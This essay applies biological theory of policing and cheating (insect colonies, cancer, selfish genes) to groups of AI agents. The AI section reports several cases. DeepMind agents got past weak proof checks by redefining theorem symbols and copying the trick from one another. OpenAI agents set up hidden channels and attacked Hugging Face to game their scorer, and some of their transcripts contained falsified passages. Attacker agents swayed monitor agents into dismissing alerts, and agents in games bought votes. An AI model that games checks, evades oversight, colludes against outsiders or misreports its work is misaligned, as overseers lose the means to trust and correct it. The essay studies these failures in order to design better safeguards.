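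*w* = (*A* − *Ca* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*)(1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*).

- *z* is how selfishly the animal competes, and *Z* is the group's average.
- *a* is how much the animal invests in policing. *A* is the group's average, which is also the proportion of competition that policing suppresses.
- *C* is the cost of investing fully in policing.

The first bracket is the animal's share of the food, minus what it spends on policing. Policing divides the proportion *A* of the food equally, and animals get the rest according to how selfishly they compete. The second bracket is the amount of food the group has, which falls as unpoliced selfishness rises.

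The outcome depends on *R*, an animal's average relatedness to its group, counting itself as a member. Without policing, selfishness settles at 1 − *R* and each animal's fitness is *R*. Policing can spread from there if

*C* < 1 − *R*.

In a group of four unrelated animals, *R* is 1/4, because each animal is a quarter of its own group. Without policing, selfishness settles at 0.75 and fitness at 0.25. If full policing reduces an animal's fitness by 10% and one animal invests 0.01 in it, the group's average policing rises by 0.0025, which saves 0.0025 × 0.75, or about 0.0019, of the food per animal. The enforcer loses 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.00025, so it gains more than seven times what it loses. Policing then increases until it suppresses all competition, and each animal's fitness reaches 0.9.

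Close relatives gain much less from policing. If *R* is 0.95, they restrain themselves enough that fitness is 0.95 without it. Full policing, which uses up 0.1, would lower fitness to 0.9.

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, objected to the formula's implicit assumption that policing costs less when selfishness has left the group with little food. The formula assumes this because it puts the cost of policing inside the first bracket. If policing costs the same however badly the group is doing, the condition in this example becomes *C* < *R*(1 − *R*).

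| Average relatedness (*R*) | Selfishness without policing | Highest cost at which policing spreads, Frank's formula | Highest cost, if the cost is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

El Mouden and colleagues found that policing with a fixed cost does best at intermediate relatedness, because strangers get too small a share of the benefit and close relatives have too little selfishness to suppress. In a group of 1,000 strangers, policing would have to cost less than about 0.001. El Mouden and colleagues also found that full policing evolves only if it recovers everything that selfishness destroys, and that policing is easier to maintain than to start.

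Policing is a greater burden for weaker members than for stronger ones. Frank (1996) showed that small differences in strength are enough for the stronger animals to do most of the policing while the weaker ones stop. This fits the tree wasp and the buff-tailed bumblebee, in which a single queen does about half of the egg-eating.

Honeybees fit the formula less well, because eating a worker's egg does not directly produce more food. In *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, Frank (2003) treated worker policing separately, as a shift of reproduction from workers to the queen. He noted that nobody had yet shown that workers prevented from reproducing put more effort into the colony. The later comparison of ten species provides part of the missing evidence, since fewer workers developed ovaries where policing was more effective.

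### Six models of enforcement

The animals in Frank's model police one another, but a host can also police its symbionts, and a cell can police itself. Ågren and colleagues therefore built six models, each based on one kind of cooperation.

| Setting | Cheating | Enforcement | When enforcement spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules in an early cell | Getting copied extra times | Blocking the molecule that makes the extra copies | Blocking takes less effort than copying |
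| Bacteria living inside cells that fuse | Killing the other parent's bacteria | A nuclear gene removes one parent's bacteria | Almost any cost, in simulations |
| A simple animal | Becoming cancerous | Self-destruction | Cancerous mutations are common enough to outweigh the cost |
| A group of animals | Fighting for a larger share | Punishment | The cost is low and the group is not too closely related |
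| Squid and glowing bacteria | Not glowing | Harming dark bacteria | The danger from dark bacteria outweighs the cost |
| Flowers and pollinators | Biting through the flower to steal nectar | Tougher flowers | Theft costs the plant more than tougher flowers do |

In the cancer model, whether a defence is worthwhile depends on the animal's size. Ågren and colleagues estimate that in an early animal about one cell division in nine million would have produced a cancerous cell. An animal of ten million cells would then produce 1.1 of these on average, and 67% of such animals would get a fatal cancer. If every cancerous cell self-destructed, but this defence reduced fitness by 5%, average fitness would still rise from 0.33 to 0.95. An animal of 100,000 cells would produce only 0.011 cancerous cells on average, so the same defence would reduce fitness more than cancer would. The one-in-nine-million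 estimate depends on a guess that one in a thousand gene-breaking mutations leads to cancer.

In the model of fusing cells, bacteria that kill their rivals reach twice as many offspring, so they spread as long as the killing reduces the offspring's fitness by less than half. But when two sets of killers meet, they destroy each other and the offspring dies. Once nearly all the bacteria are killers, a nuclear gene that removes one set in time saves the offspring, even if the removal does it serious harm.

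Natural selection is less likely to favour punishment among relatives because the punisher harms its own kin. In a group of ten half-siblings, Frank's formula allows policing to spread if its fitness cost is below about 0.68. If punishment is as severe as exile, the limit in the animal-group model falls to about 0.58.

Success can also undermine enforcement. If all the bacteria glow, a squid that doesn't enforce cooperation does slightly better than squid that do. Enforcement may then decline until dark bacteria return, and the cycle starts again. A steady supply of dark bacteria from the sea would prevent this by keeping enforcement worthwhile.

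Enforcement evolved in all six models over a wide range of fitness losses from enforcing, and the size of that loss was what mainly limited it. The models are weaker evidence of how common enforcement is, because Ågren and colleagues based them on known or suspected examples, and biologists have measured few of the real losses. None of the models includes the harm from punishing the wrong member or cheaters evolving a way around enforcement.

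### Shared interests

Enforcement should be strongest where most members lose from cheating. The clearest example is a model of replicating molecules, in which Ågren and colleagues removed the benefit that policing brings to the whole cell and kept everything else the same. Policing could then spread only if relatedness exceeded 1, which is impossible.

Genomes generally fit this expectation. But the *t* haplotype in mice, which has no clear suppressor, suggests that a shared interest doesn't guarantee that a suitable mutation will arise.

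Most members also don't need to share an interest in policing if one of them is powerful enough to police the rest. A squid alone controls which bacteria thrive in its light organ, and the bacteria gain nothing from policing one another for it.

### Prevention and punishment

Most of these groups combine measures that make cheating difficult with measures that act against cheaters. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and they also eat one another's eggs. Bodies repair DNA and shed short-lived cells, and they also kill damaged cells. In genomes, fair meiosis leaves fewer drivers for suppressors to counteract.

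Where prevention is missing, as in *Melipona* bees, workers have to kill surplus queens that the colony has already fed. By contrast, wild social amoebae seem to depend mostly on prevention, through high relatedness, and show little punishment.

Punishment can also deter cheating, but only if the tendency to cheat is passed on. Honeybees inherit this tendency, but most cancers start with new mutations, so killing cancer cells in one animal doesn't make the next animal's cells less likely to cheat.

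### Failures late in life

A defence against cancer adds less to an animal's fitness once the animal has finished reproducing. If an animal has had 98% of its offspring by some age, preventing every later cancer raises its fitness by at most 2%. A defence that reduced fitness by 3% in other ways would not spread, however many old animals it saved.

This probably explains part of the rise in cancer with age, but the rise alone is weak evidence of it. Cancer needs several mutations, so it would become more common with age even if the defences never weakened. The lower p53 activity in old mice is more direct evidence. But most zoo animals with tumours died before reaching their species' average lifespan, so not all cancers occur at ages when selection is weak.

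Policing also lapses in honeybee colonies that have permanently lost their queen, but a change in the workers' incentives explains this better than a defence wearing out. The idea of a defence wearing out does not apply to drivers, which cheat during reproduction itself.

### How enforcement favours evasion

Policing can make cheaters put more effort into cheating. In a version of Frank's model where animals lose nothing by competing, they compete harder as policing gets stricter, because much of their effort is wasted on getting past it. Frank compares them to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings them to the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, the group would do worse than one that had never been policed.

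If competing harms the animals that do it, they compete hardest under moderate policing, when evasion still has a reasonable chance of working. Very strict policing makes competing pointless, so they compete less. The ten-species comparison fits this pattern for moderate to strict policing, but none of those species had very weak policing, so it can't test whether animals also compete less there.

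Immune attacks on tumours also favour better evasion, whereas in Scott and West's model selection makes distorters harmful enough for suppressors to spread.

### Cheaters that move between groups

The Cape bee clone and the Tasmanian devils' tumour outlived the groups they exploited because they moved to new ones, and the *P* element moved between species of fruit fly. Ordinary cancers kill far more animals than contagious ones do, but each has to arise anew from a healthy cell.

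Ågren and colleagues point out that even occasional gene transfer between bacteria can favour genetic elements that harm their carriers, as sex does in animals and plants.

However, movement alone does not make cheating succeed. Bobtail squid control the bacteria they take in from the sea, but honeybee colonies often fail to recognise parasitic Cape workers.

### Does relatedness do most of the work?

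Some biologists think enforcement matters less than this comparison suggests. Jacobus Boomsma, who developed the monogamy hypothesis, argues that conflict had little to do with the origin of bodies or of insect colonies with permanent workers (summarised in Bourke 2023, *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*). In his account, both kinds of group began with a pair committed for life, an egg and a sperm or a queen and her mate. No new genes entered afterwards, so the relatedness that favours helping lasted as long as the group did. He sees worker policing as only a later refinement of a system that already existed.

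Bourke agrees about bodies, because the cells of a young clone have an *r* of 1 to one another, so there is no conflict between them. He disagrees about insects, because families are not clones. A daughter may help her mother without conflict. But if she develops as a worker and a sister becomes a queen instead, she gives up offspring with an *r* of 1/2 for nieces and nephews with an *r* of 1/4 or 3/8. Conflict also arises when a daughter replaces her mother as the breeder. The daughter loses nothing in relatedness, but her mother gets grandchildren in place of children, and her sisters get nieces and nephews in place of siblings.

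Bourke thinks colonies had to overcome these conflicts before workers could lose the ability to mate. He suggests that resolving conflict made colonies more productive and therefore larger. In a larger colony, each worker had less chance of replacing the queen, which reduced conflict further. Boomsma assumes that early colonies were already closed to outside mates, so his account includes no struggle over replacing the queen. Bourke doubts that they were always closed.

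*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) shows mathematically that if only the queen reproduces, there is no natural selection within the colony. Biologists can then treat the colony as a single organism that maximises its own reproduction. This supports the idea that some insect societies need no policing. Honeybee colonies come close to meeting the condition, but partly because workers police each other by eating worker-laid eggs.

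The strongest experimental evidence that relatedness limits cheating comes from social amoebae, in which cheaters spread when researchers mixed the cells in every generation. Ågren and colleagues add that obligate multicellularity, in which cells can no longer live alone, has evolved only in groups whose cells are clones.

Genomes are the clearest evidence for enforcement over kinship as the main explanation for cooperation, because kinship can't explain why different genes cooperate. It can't explain partnerships between species either. Some fig trees drop fruits whose wasps laid eggs without pollinating, and wasps carry pollen more often in fig species that do this more readily. Honeybee workers are only loosely related, which suggests that enforcement is also the main reason they cooperate today.

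Animal bodies depend on both, because relatedness makes self-destruction worthwhile but cannot stop a new mutant from multiplying.

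## AI agents that cheat and AI agents that object

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools that let it carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents affect one another when they edit the same files, compete for the same customers or use the same computing service. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of a shared online service. Each agent serves its own user best by using the service freely, but if most agents do so, it slows down for everyone. Programs that collect training data for language models have already overloaded some small code-hosting sites and knocked them offline.

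*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on groups of its own Claude models. In one run, agents sharing a queue for computing jobs submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a simulated market, groups of three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers still matched one another's prices when they had no direct way to communicate.

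In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same program, and they began to sabotage one another's work. When the agents ran on Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

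### One hundred agents and 71 problems

In September 2026 Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the team had set out to see how agents collaborate, and the agents cheated without being prompted to.

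The researchers ran 100 copies of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, the copies had the same core instructions but different mathematical personas, and the researchers presented them to one another as peers at a scientific conference. The copies had to prove 71 mathematical statements, which ranged from easy exercises to unproved conjectures. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

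The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof it accepted. They could also complain to the organisers. They were told that proofs had to be genuine and that the system would detect any attempt to get around the checks and give no credit for it.

The actual checks were much weaker. According to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), the program looked for forbidden commands, compared the submitted code with a template and confirmed that Lean accepted it. It did not fully check whether the proof still established the intended statement.

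After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta, stuck on one of the rest, found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the statement became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The system accepted the fake proofs and put them in the library. Other agents, searching the library for useful techniques, worked out the trick and copied it, and some shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Their average time per problem fell from about 90 seconds before the trick to 48 seconds after it, although some of the remaining problems were open conjectures.

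The researchers sorted the agents into four groups, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*. Nine were exploiters, which used the trick despite their instructions. Five were converts, which hesitated or refused at first and then cheated. Another 24 were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and objected. The other 62 never noticed the trick and kept working on genuine proofs until the problems ran out. As with "cheating" in biology, words such as "refuse" describe what the agents did and don't imply a mind.

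Only 38 agents faced the choice, and 24 of them objected. Of the 29 that did not cheat straight away, five did so within half an hour, and more might have if the problems had lasted longer. It is also unknown what the 62 unaware agents would have done.

This split among copies of one model is surprising, because Anthropic found that copies tend to act alike. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of a shared program. The DeepMind agents' different personas may have contributed to the split, as may differences in what each agent had read before it came across the fakes.

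### Why some agents gave in

Judging by their notes, the converts seem to have stopped believing the threat of punishment. Prover-mu at first treated the warning about zero credit as real. After seeing other agents' fake proofs enter the library without consequences, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

Cheating also made it harder for honest agents to succeed, because the system locked each problem as soon as one agent had submitted an accepted proof, even a fake one. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" but began cheating after they had repeatedly submitted first. Prover-zeta recorded an ethical dilemma, then decided to cheat faster as fewer problems remained.

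If the cheaters took the 34 problems in random order and at a steady rate, half were gone after 13.5 minutes. An honest agent that needed longer than that for a proof would more often than not have lost its problem to a cheater. Each fake made cheating more attractive, because fewer problems were left and another cheater had gone unpunished.

These explanations come from the agents' own notes, which may not give the real causes of the agents' behavior. To test the explanations, the researchers would have had to run the same task without the lock, or with a penalty the agents could see.

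### Objectors without sanctions

Prover-beta checked the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, and filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheaters. It then wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho used its own test file to confirm the flaw but did not exploit it. It warned the others on the public board, reported the flaw and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had started using the trick themselves, suggested ways to fix the checks.

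None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. No researcher read the complaints until after the run, and even an organiser watching at the time would have had less than half an hour to respond. The boycott put no pressure on the cheaters because they did not need prover-beta's help. Each honest agent that stopped work also left them with one fewer competitor.

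Paglieri and colleagues blame the design of the group. They expect that patching the checks would lead to an endless race with agents looking for new flaws. They recommend rules that agents help make and penalties that grow with repeated offences, ideas from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources such as fisheries. They also recommend giving agents open, monitored channels, because agents without them may set up hidden ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* The library and the private messages spread the trick, but they also let other agents discover the fakes and warn one another.

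The study shows that objections without sanctions failed once, but the researchers did not test whether giving agents sanctions would work. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, but the detailed timeline comes from the first documented run, and every agent was a copy of one model. Prover-phi also guessed that the organisers had included the open problems to test the agents' honesty, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

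### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had behaved very differently. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

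OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had accidentally given them impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

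During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues say that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

In August 2026, while outside investigations were still under way, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. He describes agents citing their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. The agents' records may also be incomplete, because roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified passages.

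The attack was not the first time OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate. In mid-June, according to Clark, agents posted about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to look up information without writing anything online, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

The two cases differ in too many other ways to show that open channels lead agents to report cheating and hidden ones lead them to conspire. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find OpenAI's hidden board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have gathered the agents least likely to object. In the DeepMind run, the library was open to every agent. OpenAI was also using models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests, and it had switched off its monitoring systems. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under the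 direction of other agents made them more likely to defer to the group.

The two groups also had different incentives. DeepMind's cheaters harmed their own group by taking problems that other agents wanted. A general way to fool OpenAI's scoring program would have helped every agent on the board, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Most of these agents were cooperating with one another in the biological sense, at the expense of Hugging Face and OpenAI. An agent that reported the attack would have been protecting outsiders.

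### A committed minority

In both cases, some agents treated other agents' behaviour as a reason to join in. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, measured this kind of influence among 12 copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The copies acted as security monitors that could either pass an alert to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs and remembered what their last five partners had chosen. Under their instructions, they gained 100 points for matching a partner's choice and lost 50 for differing.

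After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with others that always dismissed the alert, whatever the evidence. This changes what the honest agents remember. Suppose *k* of *N* agents always dismiss, and the others dismiss a fraction *m* of the time. The chance that a remembered choice was a dismissal is then about

((*N* − *k*)*m* + *k*)/*N*.

If four of the 12 agents always dismiss and the other eight dismiss half the time, about two-thirds of remembered choices are dismissals. The honest agents then dismiss more often, which raises the proportion again, until both rates settle.

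Magistrali and Shani measured how honest agents responded to different numbers of remembered dismissals before the attack. They used the results to predict how often honest agents would dismiss an ambiguous alert during the attack.

| Agents that always dismiss | Predicted dismissals by honest agents | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 of 12 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 of 12 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

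The predictions are close, but the observed range is so narrow that guessing 65% for every row would also have met the researchers' target of coming within five points.

When the researchers replaced six attackers with fresh honest agents after either 5 or 30 rounds, dismissals returned to near their earlier level. This fits their estimate that the group has only one stable state. They estimated that any gap from that state would shrink by at least a tenth at each step, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the gap might not shrink at all. When they removed the attackers without replacing them, all four groups recovered, but each later went back to dismissing most alerts for a time.

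Letting honest agents read one another's reasons gave mixed results. With three attackers and one type of alert, the attack raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when reasons were hidden, but did not raise them when reasons were visible. With six attackers and a slightly different alert, groups gave in sooner when they could read the real reasons than when they saw random words instead.

The experiment shows how a minority can shift a borderline judgement. The alerts had no clearly correct answer, and the researchers had told the honest agents to match one another. The attackers' only goal was to dismiss alerts. Real agents under weaker pressure to conform, or with a clear rule to follow, might be harder to sway.

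### Punishment among language models

The honest monitors had no way to punish the attackers, and neither did the agents in an experiment by Willis and colleagues. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for shared-resource games, some with instructions to be selfish and others with instructions to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who copied the model and instructions of more successful users.

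In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. In one of the games, a public goods game in which the pot doubles, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in if the group has four members and about 3% if it has 64.

Punishment can prevent this decline, at least in simple simulations. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten agents that shared a renewable resource and could give up some of their own payoff to punish those that took too much. Cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15. The agents followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, and the researchers ran the test mainly to check that the simulation reproduced what happens among people.

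In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave language models the power to punish. Five agents played a public goods game in which each received 20 tokens per round, and the shared pool grew by 60% before being split equally. A contributor got back only 0.32 of each token, so an agent earned 13.6 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them.

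In some groups, one agent was a manager who could see every contribution and spend up to ten tokens a round on punishment. Each token spent took three from the target. Spending five tokens on an agent would therefore make contributing nothing a loss, and the manager could punish two agents this much each round. If a punished agent contributed everything in the next round, the manager's own share would rise by 6.4 tokens, more than the manager had spent on the punishment.

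Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials of 20 rounds for each set-up and counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything. Of the six models they tested, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus cooperated least without a manager. The table shows how often they cooperated in groups of copies of the same model.

| | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% | 0% |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
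| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager with the rise from the first row to the last. But most of that rise also occurred when agents could send messages and had no manager. The results also vary a lot by chance. Without messages or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another that seems to have used the same rules.

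Groups that mixed five of the six models provide a fairer test, because the agents could send messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixtures cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the mixture that left it out. In a separate test, four copies of Claude kept one copy of Qwen cooperating 99.5% of the time with no manager. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector in five but not two. Their results suggest that containing a defector also depends on which models the peers are, because the mixture without Grok had only one serious defector, Qwen, and still lost at least nine points.

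Managers could misuse their position too. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models offered other agents private favours for votes, up from two without a salary. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their first manager in 27 elections. Qwen kept breaking its promises even when a manager could punish it.

In smaller models, punishment can make things worse. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a similar game in which any agent could pay to punish another. In the human experiment it replicated, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but among the language models it lowered them slightly. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), agents that contributed more were punished more. Part of this pattern may come from errors in converting the models'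 written answers to numbers.

These models are much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepMind's objectors seem to have identified the fake proofs correctly, but they had no sanctions to use, so it is unclear whether they would have punished the right agents.

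## What biology suggests for policing AI agents, and where the comparison fails

Worker bees can eat eggs laid by other workers, but DeepMind's objecting agents had no comparable power. Several researchers have proposed modelling AI systems' defences on biological ones, most often the immune system.

### What researchers have borrowed

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a split among researchers who try to make AI models act as people want. Some study only a model's inputs and outputs, while others examine its internal calculations. Each approach misses things that the other might catch, and the paper points out that the immune system uses many kinds of cell at once. It also recommends checking a model with a different method from the one used to train it. If developers train a model until it passes a test and then judge it by the same test, the result is "doomed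 to success". The paper acknowledges that such analogies have inherent limits.

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, design a six-layer defence that operates while an agent works. One layer acts like skin, keeping the agent away from some operations before it reasons about them. Another passes new defences from agent to agent. They liken training to giving an agent a constitution, and the immune layers to law enforcement. They propose measuring an "autoimmunity rate", how often the defence interferes with harmless behaviour. They list four contributions, none of which is an experiment.

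Other writers compare misaligned agents, which pursue ends their developers or users did not intend, to cancer. A forum post by a systems architect, *Cancer as a Multi-Agent Alignment Failure*, argues that cancer cells have lost contact with the body's shared goal, and that restoring the signals between cells might work better than killing the cancerous ones. Restoring signals could help only if the cheaters still respond to them, and a cell without working p53 has lost one of its main ways of responding.

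*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) uses the comparison with cancer more carefully. Like cancer cells in a body, harmful AI agents could take over a population if they left more successors than others. Anyone proposing a control should therefore specify how it changes the rate at which variants arise, multiply or pass on their traits, and derive testable predictions, rather than rely only on its resemblance to the immune system.

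Like a selfish gene, which can spread without helping its carrier, a message that leads agents to repeat it could spread without helping them or their users. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares groups of agents to bacteria, which pass some genes to unrelated cells. Strategies and worldviews can likewise spread between agents through text, code and files, even if the agents run on different models.

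### Does selection favour selfish AIs?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will tend to make AI agents selfish. Selection needs only individuals that differ, successors that resemble them, and differences that affect how many successors they leave. AI systems can meet all three conditions, since developers copy and adapt the models that do well. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and are hard to switch off. As with cheating in biology, this doesn't require intent.

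In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets the three conditions but reject the conclusion. They argue that blind selection produces selfish creatures, but that AI development is closer to domestication, in which people decide which animals breed. Many dog breeds are obedient because owners kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Market competition need not change this, because buyers and regulators also do some of the selecting. Flying, for example, has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely.

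Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and may build lethal military AI. They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems dangerously selfish if the systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral".

An AI system that understood how people choose between models might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so selection could not have made it selfish. Selfishness could come from selection only if it built up over many generations without designers noticing and acting against it, which Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect. Their argument depends on how good the designers' checks are. If the DeepMind run had been part of training, its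 checks would have rewarded the agents for their fake proofs.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is less Darwinian because developers borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. This is a fair point about models, but it doesn't apply to tricks. The fake-proof trick spread from agent to agent without any agent having to reproduce.

A 2026 paper on "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* disputed Boudry and Friederich's view. The journal then published a commentary by Boudry and a short reply from the paper's authors, according to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* Boudry and Friederich also disagree about the wider danger of AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of their paper, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried than he is.

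### Combine internal and external safeguards

In an animal's body, the immune system can still kill a cell that fails to self-destruct when it should. AI agents can also have both internal and external safeguards, with training as the internal one and monitors, access limits and other agents as the external ones.

Using several safeguards together works best if they fail for different reasons. One mutation can both stop a cell from destroying itself and protect it from T cells. Similarly, a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots.

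Designers also have to decide what happens when two checks disagree. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. Each check stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 100 |
| Two checks, either can block | 9.9 | 199 |
| Two checks, both must object | 8.1 | 1 |

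*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the middle arrangement, in which an action needs two independent approvals, to a genetic circuit that responds only when two inputs are present. This arrangement suits cases where a mistaken block does little harm, as when a honeybee eats one of the queen's eggs by mistake. The last arrangement suits cases where a mistaken block does a lot of harm, but it lets through about two of the ten harmful actions.

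### Remove the gain from cheating

Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, which removes nearly all the gain from laying them. Fair meiosis prevents most genes from gaining by cheating.

Suppose a successful cheat is worth *G* to an agent, honest work is worth *H*, and enforcement cancels the gain from a proportion *q* of cheats. If there is no other penalty, cheating pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *H*.

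If honest work is worth half as much as cheating, enforcement has to cancel at least half of the cheats. For an agent stuck on an impossible task, honest work is worth nothing (*H* = 0), so cheating is the better option unless enforcement cancels every cheat. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and the first DeepMind agent to cheat was stuck on a problem.

Designers could reduce the share of cheats that enforcement has to stop in two ways. They could make an agent lose as much when it is caught as it gains when it isn't. An agent with no honest option would then gain nothing on average from cheating once enforcement catches half of all cheats. Or they could give some credit for reporting that a task seems impossible. If that report is worth a tenth of a successful cheat, enforcement has to cancel 90% of cheats instead of all of them. The cases described here don't directly test either idea.

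*Evolution of worker policing* (2016), a mathematical model of insect colonies, suggests a way to measure how well policing works. In the model, the number of workers that police and how hard they police matter only through their effect on the share of males that are the queen's sons. For AI agents, the equivalent would be the share of cheats that still benefit the cheater. DeepMind's agents filed many complaints, but every fake proof kept its credit.

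Removing the gain from cheating reduces it only if cheaters respond to the loss. In bees, this response evolved through selection over many generations. AI agents can respond through training, or by anticipating what will happen to them. Training can also backfire. *Interactive Alignment* warns that weak defences give rogue agents a dangerous training signal, much as an antibiotic that kills only some bacteria favours the resistant ones.

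### Give enforcers an interest in the result

Most genes in a genome benefit from suppressing a driver, but agents that gain nothing from honest results have no such reason to police one another.

An agent scored only on its own task makes a poor enforcer. If a group of 100 shares the benefit of stopping a cheat equally, the agent that stops it gets only a hundredth of that benefit. The effort is worthwhile for the agent only if the group gains more than 100 times what the agent loses by making it. Designers can get around this by rewarding agents directly for reporting cheats, which evolution could not do.

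But a reward for every report would encourage agents to report everything. Suppose a correct report earns *R*, a false one loses *F*, and the agent thinks the report is correct with probability *p*. Reporting then pays when

*p* > *F*/(*R* + *F*).

If the penalty for a false report is four times the reward for a correct one, an agent should report only when it is more than 80% sure. Designers could set the threshold high where false accusations do a lot of harm and low where they do little. Someone has to find out which reports were correct, which is hard if the enforcers understand the work better than the people who check them.

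Designers can also appoint agents only to police others. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests agents that watch others in real time and step in when behaviour crosses a set risk threshold. It also warns that the police could become a means of surveillance or control that is open to abuse. The vote-buying in Seyedin and colleagues' games was a mild example of such abuse, and the tree wasps' "corrupt" policing may be another.

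One monitor cannot see every interaction in a large population, so *Interactive Alignment* suggests using the surrounding agents as a distributed detection system. This should work better when bystanders lose from the cheating, as DeepMind's honest agents did when cheaters took their problems. But OpenAI's agents expected to gain from the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed outsiders. In such cases, at least some enforcers have to be accountable to people outside the group.

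### Strengthen defences as populations grow

Large animals get far less cancer than their size predicts because each of their cells is much less likely to become cancerous. The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious incident during a run. The chance of at least one incident is about 9.5% with 1,000 agents and above 99.99% with 100,000. To keep the risk at 9.5% with 100,000 agents, each agent's chance of causing an incident would have to fall to one in a million.

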